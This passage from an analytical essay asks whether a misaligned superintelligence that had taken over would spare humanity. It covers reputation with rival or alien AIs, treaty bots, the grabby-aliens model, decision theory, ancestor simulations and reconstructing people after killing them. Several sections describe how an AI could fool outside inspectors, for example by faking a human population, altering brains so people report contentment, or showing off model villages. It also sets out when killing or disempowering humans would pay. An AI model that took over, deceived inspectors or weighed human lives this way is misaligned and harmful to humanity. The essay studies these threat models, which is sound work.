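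Letting a stranger read its code also exposes an AI's weaknesses. The skill needed to read the code would also let the stranger simulate the AI and look for an input that makes it surrender. If a deal would make the AI a tenth richer, sharing its code is a bad bet when there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the stranger will use it to take everything. The AI can't estimate that chance well without knowing how strong the stranger is. Assadi argues more generally that rational parties often fail to reach agreements because they can't prove their strength without giving away an advantage.

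Living humans reveal much less. A rival could visit them, question them and compare their accounts with old archives without learning how to attack the AI that kept them.

### Building a third AI, or merging into one

Two AIs could keep their own minds private by building the third AI that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest and having it carry out their agreement. Assadi calls such a machine a "treaty bot". It could be much simpler than its designers and therefore easier to verify. The two AIs would have to show each other only its design.

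He sees two ways joint construction could fail. One party might hide a back door in the design, or the less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect what it was agreeing to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the second problem would keep humans from taking part, because people could neither propose a trustworthy mind nor tell a fair proposal from one that would cheat them. A weak AI bargaining with a much stronger one might have much the same problem. Joint construction therefore works best between near equals, and an AI that couldn't check the design would have to judge its partner by how that partner had treated others who couldn't check.

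The AIs could also replace themselves with a single successor that values what each of them wants, after which neither would have to trust the other again. Suppose one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, they are equally strong, and a war would destroy a fifth of the matter they are fighting over. If they fight, each can expect to end up with 40 percent of the matter. If they build a successor that divides the matter evenly between paperclips and staples, each gets 50 percent.

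Either AI might cheat while they build the successor, so a merger needs trust at the start, and a good record could still help bring one about. It would help much less afterwards, because if every powerful AI on Earth joined, no rival there would be left to judge how the successor treated people. The merged goals would include human welfare only if one of the AIs had already cared about it or humans had been strong enough to demand a share.

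## The case built on alien AIs

A superintelligence that had beaten every rival on Earth, or merged with them, might still meet AIs from other worlds. It could not rule them out by looking at the sky, because light from distant civilizations may not have reached Earth yet. This version of the track-record argument works even if no aliens exist, because an AI that thinks they might exist and might someday judge it has a reason to keep its makers alive. This policy is sometimes called preserving progenitors.

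### When expanding civilizations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how long such an AI might wait. The paper distinguishes quiet aliens from "grabby" ones, which expand fast, visibly change the regions they take over and stop only where they meet each other. Its model of grabby aliens needs three numbers.

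One is the number of hard steps in the evolution of advanced life. A hard step is a development, perhaps the origin of life, that would usually take far longer than a planet has. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. On planets that complete them all, each step and the time left at the end take up equal shares of T on average. Earth's window for life is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If those 1.1 billion years are one share, the window contains about 4.9 shares, which suggests 3.9 steps plus the time left. The first life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and using that as one share suggests 12.5 steps. After some adjustments, Hanson and colleagues use a middle value of 6 and a range of 3 to 12.

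To estimate how often grabby civilizations arise, Hanson and colleagues use today's date and assume that humanity is a typical example of a civilization that might be about to expand. They estimate the last number, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no grabby aliens. If these aliens spread slowly, their territories should look larger than the full moon in our sky. If they spread at close to the speed of light, we would barely see them before they arrived. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

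The model also explains why humans appeared so early. Without grabby aliens, more than 99 percent of advanced life should arise after today, unless advanced life takes very few hard steps to evolve and planets stay habitable for a fairly short time. If grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, advanced life has to evolve early, before they occupy the empty space.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that our descendants could meet grabby aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives their results for two sets of assumptions.

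| Chance of having met aliens | Six hard steps, half light speed | Twelve hard steps, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

Each civilization would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A superintelligence from Earth would therefore probably meet a power of similar scale that it could not ignore or easily defeat.

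The Grabby Aliens website says "Advanced aliens really are out there", but the paper calls the model "plausibly over-simplified". One difficulty is that Hanson and colleagues assume humanity is typical of civilizations at their origin. If we are instead typical of all observers, we should expect to live inside a huge civilization, because nearly all observers would. We don't, so *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* concludes that either almost no civilizations grow large or this kind of reasoning is faulty. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, makes an anthropic argument against grabby aliens in particular, based on which observers we should expect to be.

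*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the model in tension with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere, because the model puts us in an empty region of a mostly full universe. The paper adds that astronomers could test the idea by searching distant galaxies.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would notice alien expansion, since machines might spread without much changing how a galaxy looks. If so, an empty-looking sky is weak evidence that nobody has come. Hanson and colleagues accept that they could not estimate expansion speed if alien territory looked only subtly different. But in their model, speed has little effect on when civilizations meet, because slower ones also start closer together.

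It would make more difference if advanced civilizations seldom expanded at all. *What can we say about the cosmic host* lists reasons they might not: they could run into ecological limits, hide from one another, or sleep for billions of years until the universe cools enough for more efficient computing. An AI could still run into a hidden or sleeping civilization, but it couldn't predict when.

### How likely contact has to be

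The argument can survive a good deal of doubt about the model. Suppose the AI ends up with a hundred thousand galaxies, the low end of the range. Hanson and colleagues count many small galaxies, so the average one has about a hundred million stars. If each star has as much easily available solid matter as Turchin assumes for the inner Solar System, the AI will have 1.2 × 10³⁵ tons. Suppose its neighbors' trust would save 1 percent of this from destruction in a war. V is then 1.2 × 10³³ tons, and C, the mass of Turchin's habitat for all of humanity, is 10¹¹ tons. With d still at one percentage point, sparing humans is worthwhile if m, the chance of contact, is greater than

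10¹¹ / (0.01 × 1.2 × 10³³) ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹,

or about one in 120 billion billion. None of the criticisms above would justify that much confidence that the AI will never meet anyone.

The threshold is higher if sparing humans delays the AI's expansion. Bostrom estimates that each year of delay loses about a billionth of what the AI could achieve. At that rate, m would have to exceed 1 in 100,000 to justify a delay of one year, and 1 in 10,000 to justify a decade. These thresholds are still low for an AI that takes the grabby aliens model at all seriously.

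The AI also has to be very patient. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, a forum post about how humans might influence distant AIs, points out that the argument depends on how steeply the AI discounts the future. Suppose it values each year one part in ten million less than the year before. Over 500 million years, this shrinks V by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and even certain contact would no longer justify the habitat. A paperclip maximizer might not discount at all, since it could value a paperclip equally whenever it is made. But an AI whose training had left it with even a slight preference for sooner over later would have no reason to seek the trust of aliens this far away.

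A patient AI would have to keep humans alive for a very long time. In the slower scenario, it has a one in four chance of still being alone after 2.2 billion years, twice as long as Earth is likely to remain habitable for complex life. It would eventually have to shade the planet or move everyone. It would also have to decide whether to let people evolve, and how far they could change before visitors stopped recognizing them as its makers.

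### Three ways an AI might reason

How an AI prepares to meet other AIs may depend on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions. The three main theories differ on how an AI should play a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

- Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The AI's move has no effect on the copy's move, so it defects.
- Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the AI would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Cooperating would be a sign that the copy had cooperated too, so it cooperates.
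- Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if the AI were setting the output of a procedure that it shares with everyone who reasons the same way. The same procedure produces both moves, so it cooperates.

A functional reasoner might spare its makers because it expects similar AIs elsewhere to follow the same policy. An evidential reasoner might spare humans because doing so would be a sign that it gets along with its neighbors, or kill them because doing so would be a sign that it is ruthless, and ruthless AIs might survive more often. A functional reasoner would not kill humans for that reason, because killing them wouldn't make it any better at surviving.

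Nearly all of the track-record argument applies to a causal reasoner, which would spare humans only for the effects of doing so. If aliens learn that an AI killed its makers and then attack it or refuse to trade with it, those are ordinary effects of the killing. The reasons in the inequality m × d × V > C are all of this kind, and they require no unusual decision theory. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, also relies on standard economic ideas, such as competition between jurisdictions and trading on credit, and finds that a self-interested superintelligence refrains from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions.

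The functional reasoner's extra motive also depends on several conditions. A paperclip maximizer gains no paperclips when an AI in another galaxy spares its own makers. It gains only if the same policy leads stronger AIs to spare weaker ones, if it might turn out to be the weaker one, and if the other AIs reason in much the same way. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that the case for this kind of cooperation is only as strong as the similarity between the parties, and AIs from different worlds may not be very similar.

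Decision theory matters more after the meeting. Once the aliens have signed a treaty they can't easily leave, a causal reasoner has no further use for humans, like Parfit's hitchhiker after he has reached town. A functional reasoner would keep humans alive if the aliens could have predicted its behavior, because aliens who foresaw a massacre would not have signed.

Whether the aliens would avenge humanity also depends partly on their decision theory. Revenge would use resources without bringing anyone back, so aliens who reason causally would take it only if others were watching. But refusing to rely on a dangerous partner protects the aliens immediately, so an AI that killed its makers should probably worry more about distrust than about revenge.

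### What aliens could check

Suppose the AI and an alien civilization start expanding at the same time, both at half the speed of light, and meet after a billion years. If we ignore the expansion of space, they meet 500 million light-years from Earth. Light from the AI's takeover would have reached the nearest alien outposts 333 million years before the meeting. The AI couldn't retrieve that light, so the aliens might arrive with their own evidence of the takeover.

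Aliens would have only crude evidence of how the AI had treated humanity. At 500 million light-years, it takes a telescope as wide as Saturn's orbit to make out something a thousand kilometers across. A civilization with thousands of galaxies might build one, and might see that the AI had dismantled the Earth or that the night side had gone dark, but it could not see whether anyone was happy. If the AI had killed everyone with a disease and left the lights on, the aliens would have no reason to suspect it.

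To learn anything more, alien AIs would have to visit Earth or take the superintelligence's word for it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that agreements between civilizations may cover only what each can verify at their shared boundary, because neither can easily check what happens deep inside the other's territory.

The AI would also have had hundreds of millions of years to prepare a deception. Let F be what it gives up to fake a human population, q the chance that the aliens find out, and L what it loses if they do. Keeping real humans is the better policy if

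C < F + q × L.

If L is the 1.2 × 10³³ tons at stake in the earlier example, this holds even when faking takes no resources, provided the chance of discovery is more than about one in 10²². Real humans would use so few resources that an AI should rarely fake their existence.

The AI would have much more reason to fake people's welfare than their survival. Free people might build a rival AI or side with the aliens, so the AI could gain far more by denying them freedom than by reusing the matter in their habitat. Contentment is also harder to check than survival. The AI could alter people's brains so that they sincerely told every visitor they were happy. If the aliens expected this, they would learn nothing from these reports, and the AI would have no reason to make anyone happy.

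This problem has no very good answer. An AI that really had treated people well could make its conduct easy to inspect by inviting observers early and keeping records that are hard to alter. But it would do this only if it expected the inspectors to be thorough.

### Humans as ambassadors

An AI could bring the evidence to the border by taking some humans with it as ambassadors when it expanded. The aliens could question them separately, examine their brains for tampering, and compare their accounts with old light from Earth. Ambassadors might be especially useful with biological aliens, or with aliens whose AI still served its makers.

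But a few well-treated ambassadors would prove little about how the AI treated everyone else. Governments have shown foreign visitors model prisons, and an AI could build a model village. The aliens would learn more if they could choose whom to interview and travel wherever they liked, but the AI would then have to let a possible enemy move freely through its territory. Ambassadors who were free to think for themselves might also tell the aliens things the AI wanted to keep secret.

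Under any of these arrangements, "preserved" could describe very different lives. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs give up little to keep humanity alive. People might live well, but they never get more than a tiny part of the universe and never regain control. *Living with AGI* describes a worse future, in which humans survive "only as tightly managed pets or biological insurance". An AI could also meet a loose standard of preservation by keeping a few thousand people at bare subsistence, or by altering people until they wanted only what it was willing to give.

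The long wait makes the quality of these lives very important. A population of ten billion with 80-year lifespans would produce about 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, around a million times as many as there have ever been. If most of those people were miserable, an AI that kept humanity alive to impress aliens could cause far more suffering than one that killed everyone quickly.

Judges who cared how humans lived could most easily check how many people there were, how long they lived, and whether they had visible diseases. Autonomy would be hard to check, and private misery even harder.

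### Whether alien AIs would care

The aliens most likely to care are those whose AIs did what their makers wanted. An AI that still served its makers could see an AI that had killed its own makers as a threat, and the aliens might feel strongly about it. Our superintelligence would not know in advance how common such AIs were. If only one in a thousand of the AIs it might meet were like this, the thresholds above would rise a thousandfold, so with a year's delay, contact would have to be more than 1 percent likely.

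If alignment is as hard as many researchers fear, most alien AIs will also have killed or sidelined their makers. Such an AI might see nothing odd in what Earth's AI did to humanity, or might take it as a sign that they had a lot in common. It might still wonder how Earth's AI would treat a weaker party, but it could look for more recent evidence than the fate of a species a billion years earlier.

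Human welfare might be a real but minor concern in a treaty between AIs over a million galaxies, roughly as animal welfare is in relations between countries. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling and won in March 2014, then signed a trade agreement with Japan that July. In 2011 it had taken the stricter step of suspending live cattle exports to Indonesia after footage showed cruelty in slaughterhouses there, but it lifted the ban after about a month. Australians cared about the animals, some of them a great deal, but their government didn't let that concern outweigh its larger interests for long.

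### Bostrom's cosmic host

Individual aliens' sympathies would matter less if powerful civilizations had agreed on how to treat the weak. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that such civilizations may have reached some form of agreement. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, which could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the owners of a simulation, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or one of many, and because we may be living in a simulation.

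The members of the host might come to share norms by dealing with one another directly, developing along similar lines, or predicting one another's choices. They might also influence places they can't reach. For example, an AI on Earth might care about what happens in a distant region that the host controls. The host can base its conduct there on how it predicts the AI will behave here, which gives the AI a reason to behave as the host would like. This resembles acausal trade, an exchange in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

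Bostrom concludes that we have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", one that is modest, lawful and cooperative. If cosmic norms protect creators, a misaligned AI that wanted to join the host would have a reason to spare humans.

But he doesn't claim that they do. His paper is mostly about what humans owe the host, and he warns against "an exclusive focus on promoting the welfare of the human species". The host might care about people out of benevolence, or mainly want new AIs that don't fight over resources. He even describes a case in which it would prefer misaligned AIs. If alignment failures nearly always produced the same goal, and most of the host's members had come from such failures, they might welcome another AI with that goal.

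He also suggests that the host may examine how an AI reached a decision as well as what it decided, and adds, "Game theory may be morally suspect." An AI that spared humans out of calculation might not impress such a host.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions several of the idea's assumptions, including that aliens would be rational in a way we would recognize, would want to influence distant regions, and could coordinate. It also distinguishes a norm from domination. If a rule holds only because one civilization can impose it with almost no effort, weaker civilizations are obeying an order, and that order need not protect anyone's creators.

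The same work proposes a short list of norms that cooperative civilizations might share. Two of them would help humans: giving some moral weight to every being whose welfare matters, and avoiding irreversible destruction. An AI could follow both and still keep us in a small habitat. The list is an informed guess. A superintelligence might make a better one, but perhaps not a much better one without evidence from actual aliens.

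### A message to Andromeda

Humans could propose a norm of their own. In November 2025, Miller and Turchin suggested in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* that humans broadcast a message to other civilizations. The message would warn them never to run code or build machines from instructions sent from Earth, since a misaligned AI might spread that way. It would also ask them to "treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well", and promise that humans would do the same for AIs that aliens create.

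The promise is a kind of mutual insurance. Humans can keep it only if they stay in control of their AI, because otherwise they won't be able to reward or punish anybody. Honoring it would help aliens who lost control of their own AI, and aliens who stayed in control could do the same for humans.

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* had proposed a harsher bargain. Humanity would commit to opposing any AI misaligned with its makers, by war if necessary, and any aligned AI whose makers had heard of the commitment and refused to join. If civilizations expand at the same speed, their resources grow with the cube of their age, so an AI twice as old as its opponent would have eight times the resources. If the chance of winning is proportional to resources, the older AI would lose one war in nine, compared with half if the two were the same age.

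If an AI thinks its first neighbor is equally old and has a 10 percent chance of being committed to such a war, it faces a 5 percent chance of losing everything. To avoid that risk, it might give its makers up to 5 percent of its resources, far more than a habitat would require. But the threat works only if the AI believes that someone would fight a ruinous war on principle. The AI may also dismiss the threat as blackmail, as Yudkowsky thought a sensible AI would dismiss threats from simulators.

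Miller and Turchin propose a gentler incentive and think it might work even if nobody is listening. The AI would know that someone could have received the message, and it would have to wait long enough for a reply to arrive before it could be sure that no one had. Partly for this reason, they suggest aiming the message at Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, so that a message and its reply would take five million years. The distance also gives the recipients time to prepare, because a ship traveling at 90 percent of light speed would arrive about 280,000 years after the message.

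Commenters doubted that the signal could cross such a distance, and one asked how large a receiver it would take. A rough calculation suggests that the signal could be received. The old radar at Arecibo had an effective power of 20 trillion watts in the direction it was pointing. With a similar transmitter, someone in Andromeda could receive about one bit per second using a quiet receiver and a dish about 350 kilometers across. At that rate, a one-megabyte message would take three months. By the time the beam reached Andromeda, it would be over a thousand light-years wide and would cover millions of stars. No one on Earth could build such a dish today, but a civilization only somewhat more advanced might. It would also have to point the dish at our galaxy while the message was arriving and work out what the message meant.

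Timing is another obstacle. One commenter argued that a warning about AI would help only aliens who had radio but no superintelligence, a stage that might last a couple of centuries. Older civilizations would already know about the danger, and might have been watching Earth for a long time. Miller and Turchin accept that nearby aliens probably know our situation, which is another reason they prefer distant ones. But a civilization of any age could act on the request about creators.

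The plan also has drawbacks. Aliens who believed the warning might distrust a well-behaved AI from Earth, and the plan's advocates might make other work on AI safety look eccentric. Some commenters feared that the signal would attract hostile aliens. Miller and Turchin reply that any society able to harm us has probably already detected life here from the chemistry of the atmosphere.

The grabby aliens model raises a more basic doubt about choosing Andromeda as the target. If one young civilization in a thousand becomes grabby, Hanson and colleagues' figures imply about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a galaxy like ours has another active civilization now, even if each lasts a million years. Andromeda is roughly similar in size, so it very probably has no active civilization. An AI that accepted the model would already expect to meet aliens much farther away, and a message to Andromeda would hardly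 change its plans.

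## Simulating human history to study rival AIs

A superintelligence that expects to meet alien AIs in hundreds of millions of years can't observe them beforehand, but it could try to predict what they will be like. Most of them presumably began as it did, when an evolved species built a machine smarter than itself. The AI could run many ancestor simulations with different starting conditions and record which AIs the simulated species build. This would give it a rough idea of how many alien AIs will want to fight and how many will want to trade. Even an AI with no interest in people might simulate them to make these predictions.

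### From forum comments to Tallinn's tree

A version of the idea appeared in comments on LessWrong by 2011. One commenter argued that even a machine whose only goal was gold atoms would preserve and simulate its history, because its origins would give it clues about the aliens it might meet.

In his talk *Why Now?*, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (2012) suggested that a superintelligence might simulate history for a friendlier reason, to talk to simulations of other possible superintelligences. Contacting real ones would be harder because light is slow to a mind that thinks very fast, travel wastes energy, and some minds are too far away ever to reach. To find good ones to talk to, it would run a history until somebody built a superintelligence, back up one step, change something and run it again, then back up two steps, and so on. This tree search saves computing because it simulates the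 past that several histories share only once.

Suppose the AI wants to simulate 1,000 outcomes, each of which takes 150 years of history to reach. Running them separately takes 150,000 simulated years. If they share their first 140 years and then branch, they take 140 + 1,000 × 10, or 10,140 years, and nearly 99 percent of that time falls in the last decade before an outcome. Tallinn used this pattern to explain why we seem to live just before the most important event in history, since almost everyone in such a branching simulation does.

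A commenter on LessWrong objected that the tree puts us too close to the end. If the branches double every year, half of all simulated time falls in the final year and only about a thousandth falls more than ten years before the end. Tallinn's audience in 2012 had more than a decade left, which would put them in that thousandth. An efficient simulator might branch far more often, in which case we should expect to be a fraction of a second from the end.

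Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, added that aliens would have their own reason to simulate humanity. Any AI that sees no aliens faces the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why none are visible. By simulating many civilizations, it could learn how often they destroy themselves and how often they expand. If a third of them expanded, self-destruction would not explain why no aliens are visible, and the AI would conclude that civilizations rarely arise. Turchin and colleagues call these runs "Fermi simulations" and think it reasonable to start them around 1900 and stop about 150 years later, since most critical choices fall in that period.

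Simulations that begin in 1900 start after intelligent life has evolved, so they can't show which earlier step is rare. The AI would have to simulate evolution as well to find that out. But alien simulators strengthen Bostrom's argument that we may be simulated, because the argument no longer depends on our own descendants surviving and staying interested in their ancestors.

### What a simulated history would take

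Bostrom estimated the computing by counting brains. He assumed that 100 billion people had lived for 50 years each and that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. His range for all of human mental history was 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² per second, so at the top of the range it would need

10³⁶ / 10⁴² = 10⁻⁶ seconds,

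or a millionth of a second.

His multiplication is slightly off. With 30 million seconds in a year, the top of the range should be

10¹¹ × 50 × (3 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁷ = 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations,

which would take the computer 15 millionths of a second. It could still get through about 67,000 complete human histories every second.

These figures are so low because the simulator computes very little besides brains. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe could take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second. But a person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, and the simulator has to supply only those bits. It can leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant galaxies as rough images, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone uses a microscope. Bostrom suggests that if anyone notices a mistake, the simulator can edit that person's memory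 or rerun the last few seconds.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated in 2025 that simulating even a low-resolution Earth would take impossible or astronomical amounts of energy. Bostrom replied that such critiques assume a fully comprehensive simulation, and *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* makes a similar complaint. Vazza's low-resolution Earth has to be compatible with observations of high-energy neutrinos, but a simulator could skip the neutrinos and invent plausible detector readings.

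A researcher interested only in AI could reduce the computing further by starting in 1900, but the run would still need about 15 percent of the total, because the 150 years that follow contain about that share of all human mental history. Simulating only the people who influence AI would reduce it much more. With a thousand detailed minds at a time instead of an average of five billion, a run would need about five million times less computing, or 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the low estimate for a brain. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting cooling and power, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. It could finish the run in about five days, or in 14 years at the high estimate.

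It may not be possible to save this much computation. The thousand people would work and argue with everybody else, so everybody else would have to be convincing, and Bostrom doubted that convincing "shadow-people" would take much less computation than real ones. Computers are also hard to fake, because people can check their results, and a simulation meant to show which AI people will build can hardly leave out the computers they use to build it. Turchin and colleagues put the bitcoin network alone at around 10²³ operations per second in 2019. At the low estimate, all living human brains together perform only about eight times as many.

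### Miller and Turchin's paperclip maximizer

In April 2025, Miller and Turchin argued in *Our Reality* that we probably already live in a simulation run to study rival AIs. Their simulator is a paperclip maximizer spreading through space and trying to predict which rivals it will meet. Evolved species vary much less than the AIs they might build, so it simulates the species first and sees which AIs they build. The results help it decide how many resources to put into weapons. If it can infer another AI's values, the two might avoid a war or begin trading before they meet.

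The simulator Tallinn describes wants a superintelligence to talk to, but the one Miller and Turchin describe would rather end the simulation just before a superintelligence appears. A simulated superintelligence might find a way to affect the real world, and real superintelligences might consider simulating one a hostile act.

The argument has four steps: humans are likely to build paperclip maximizers; humans are fairly typical, so other species often build them too; these machines will devote a lot of resources to studying rivals; and we should expect to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each step needs a probability of around 84 percent.

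Miller and Turchin also list many features of the world that their hypothesis would explain. The last column of the table gives explanations that require no simulation.

| Feature of the world | Miller and Turchin's explanation | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| We live shortly before superintelligence | Most simulated people do | Somebody has to |
| We see no aliens | A species that aliens could restrain is not worth simulating | Civilizations are rare |
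| We are early in the universe's history | AIs that start early take more space, so they get more study | Grabby aliens will soon leave no room for latecomers |
| People are racing to build dangerous AI | Cautious species build a narrower range of AIs, so they need fewer runs | Companies and countries compete |
| Innocent people suffer | A paperclip maximizer doesn't care | Nobody designed the world |
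| History has no satisfying plot | The simulator wants data, not entertainment | Nobody wrote it |
| Physics is mathematically simple | Simple laws save computing | Real laws can be simple too |

Several rows only help distinguish between types of simulator. Suffering is evidence against a simulator that is kind or wants a good story, but it is just as likely in a world that nobody simulates. Miller and Turchin also count the world's complexity as evidence for their hypothesis, because an accurate model would need it, but they concede that the simplicity of physics counts against this. They advise Sam Altman and Elon Musk to be less convinced than other readers, since lives as exciting as theirs would also suit a simulation run for entertainment.

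The reasoning in the row about cautious species is statistically sound, because a researcher learns most by sampling where results vary most. One commenter compared this to poker, where a good program spends its effort simulating hands that could go either way rather than hands a player always folds. A history simulator that did the same would rerun moments when small changes have large effects, so its people would live through many close calls. Commenters brought up the bullet that narrowly missed Donald Trump. But people remember close calls and forget most of the times when nothing came close to happening, so it's hard to know whether there have been unusually many.

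Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had suggested something similar but didn't take it very seriously. He distrusted the anthropic reasoning and thought he should act much the same whether or not he was simulated. He also pointed out that a simulator would want to know about aligned AIs that expand. So even if we are in a simulation of this kind, that tells us little about whether the AI we build will be aligned.

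Low fidelity causes a deeper problem. Another commenter noted that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that much simpler simulations, perhaps with no conscious beings in them, might predict roughly what AI humans would build. Miller and Turchin's argument requires simulations that take little enough computation to run in vast numbers but are detailed enough to contain conscious beings. The more detail the simulator can leave out, the weaker the case that we are among its subjects. They include this among their own reasons for doubt.

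The step from counting observers to believing that we are simulated is also disputed. Mark Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* examines the self-indication assumption, a rule that favors hypotheses under which more observers have exactly our experiences. If nobody runs simulations, the rule and the empty sky together suggest that civilizations like ours are common but almost never expand. If expanding civilizations simulate early ones, the rule favors a universe with enough expansion to fill it with computers. In Xu's example, simulations produce a trillion times as many people in our apparent position, which shifts the odds by a trillion to one. Xu doesn't endorse the rule. It would also let a philosopher choose between two theories of physics without an experiment, by asking which one predicts more people, and it favors simulations regardless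 of who runs them.

Miller and Turchin expect the simulation to end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they will never build one, but nobody inside could report that result. They also expect glitches, but only where noticing them won't affect AI, so someone at the Against Malaria Foundation is more likely to see one than someone at OpenAI. If glitches appear only to people who can't influence AI, they will be very hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.

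### A letter to the simulator

In July 2025 Miller and Turchin followed the essay with a letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*. They ask the simulator to keep humanity running and to make people smarter, and argue that this would help it make paperclips. For example, humans might notice its blind spots. Researchers made a superhuman Go program blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones to the board, an error the program could not detect itself. Humans could also look for weaknesses in the simulator's plans and give it practice in diplomacy.

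The letter repeats the track-record argument on behalf of simulated people. Alien AIs that serve their makers might judge the simulator by how it had treated biological civilizations. Humans who had kept control of their own AI might even make some paperclips in their universe if they predicted that the simulator would treat its simulated humans well, which would be a kind of acausal trade. Miller and Turchin ask the simulator, if it must end the simulation, to do so painlessly, after telling people the truth and making them clever enough to argue their case properly.

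Most of the services they offer depend on the upgrade, and an AI able to turn people into useful critics could probably build the critics directly. Simulating another 150 years would take at least as much computing as the first 150, and far more if the simulated world now contained a superintelligence, though Miller and Turchin call the extra computing negligible. Bostrom thought that simulating even one such advanced civilization might take too much computing power, but he has since pointed out that a simulator could end a civilization without ending the individuals in it.

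The appeal to reputation is weak too, because aliens at the border could not see what the simulator's computers were running. If they did find out, they might be more disturbed by trillions of simulations full of suffering than impressed by one the simulator had let continue.

A commenter asked whether a superintelligence running these simulations could fail to think of the letter's arguments on its own. The reply was that it runs trillions upon trillions of simulations and ignores nearly all the details, so writing the letter might slightly improve the odds that it notices the arguments. Miller and Turchin also ask for a discreet signal, preferably a boost to their own wealth, health or intelligence. Another commenter observed that the simulator could grant this only if doing so didn't affect history, so the people who benefited would have to remain obscure.

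### Predicting rivals without simulating minds

A mature AI might not need these simulations. Bostrom thought it fairly plausible that they would have negligible scientific value for a civilization so much more intelligent than ours. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another, or that an AI might directly estimate which kinds of superintelligence evolved species build. One of their commenters compared the project to studying human psychology by examining the single-celled organisms that would one day evolve into humans. The commenter would rather prepare for war with an unknown superintelligence by building weapons and studying advanced game theory.

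Simulating human history would reveal little about a rival AI's strength. After hundreds of millions of years, that strength should depend mostly on how much territory the rival holds and what physics permits, regardless of who built it. A rival's goals are more likely to reflect its origin, but a simulation that stops when people switch on their AI shows only that AI's initial goals.

Individual histories may be too chaotic to predict without simulating them. But the AI mostly needs averages, which can be much easier to predict, just as climate scientists can forecast a warmer decade without predicting each day's weather. Even if the AI needs simulations, it may not need many. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the share of histories that end in a misaligned AI to within a percentage point. About three million give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a kind of AI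 that appears once in a million histories. A planet-sized computer could run three million complete human histories in 45 seconds.

Even three million simulated histories of humanity would cover only one species. Other species will have built most of the AIs that a superintelligence meets, so it would soon learn more by simulating aliens.

### What the research needs from living people

The LessWrong commenter who described the gold-atom machine argued that humans would probably survive as objects of study, because human history is irreplaceable and could remain informative for billions of years. Living people hold information that exists nowhere else, such as their memories. Earth is also the only real case that the AI can examine closely, so it could check its simulations against what happened here.

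But once the AI has taken over, people no longer behave like a species about to build a superintelligence. The period the AI most wants to understand has ended, and what remains of it is in archives and memories, which the AI can copy. Turchin's habitat for all of humanity would be tiny by the AI's standards, but after copying these records, the AI would have little reason to build one for research.

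Others in the discussion made similar points. One thought that a single generation would supply more than enough data. Another replied that an AI would study even an inexhaustible subject only if that were the best use of its resources. It could instead study other AIs, design new life forms to test its theories, or raise a few humans for experiments. A third noted that scientific curiosity would not ensure that the AI's subjects lived long or well. An AI that wanted to see natural human behavior might keep a small group in an artificial town and never tell them what had happened to everyone else.

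Simulated people would not be survivors. If the AI scans everyone, kills them and runs a trillion simulations of the twenty-first century, it has spared nobody, even if simulating people counts as bringing them back.

The research could still affect the AI's decision to spare people, because its results bear on the inequality m × d × V > C. If one simulated species in ten builds an AI that protects its makers, the superintelligence can expect to meet other AIs that care how it treated its own makers. It has much less to fear if only one in a million does. Since it can't undo a massacre, it would be wise to wait for the results before deciding. The wait might be short if a run takes five days on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

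## Rebuilding humanity in simulation after destroying it

An AI is most likely to kill people early on, when it is in a hurry, but it may not learn what other AIs think of this until much later. Suppose a superintelligence destroys humanity soon after it is created and, hundreds of millions of years later, meets AIs that distrust it for this. It might be able to make amends by bringing people back, in bodies or in simulation, though this wouldn't undo the killing.

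Several writers have suggested parts of this idea, mostly for other reasons. Turchin advises an AI that must kill humanity to do it "in a reversible way", by freezing people's brains, or at least scanning them and keeping the data almost forever, so that it can reconstruct the people if it finds a use for them. He expects reconstruction to take less effort in the far future, when matter and computing will probably be cheaper. He also offers to compensate the AI later, in paperclips or whatever else it wants, for the atoms it gives up by letting him live. An AI could instead take the atoms first and reconstruct the people later.

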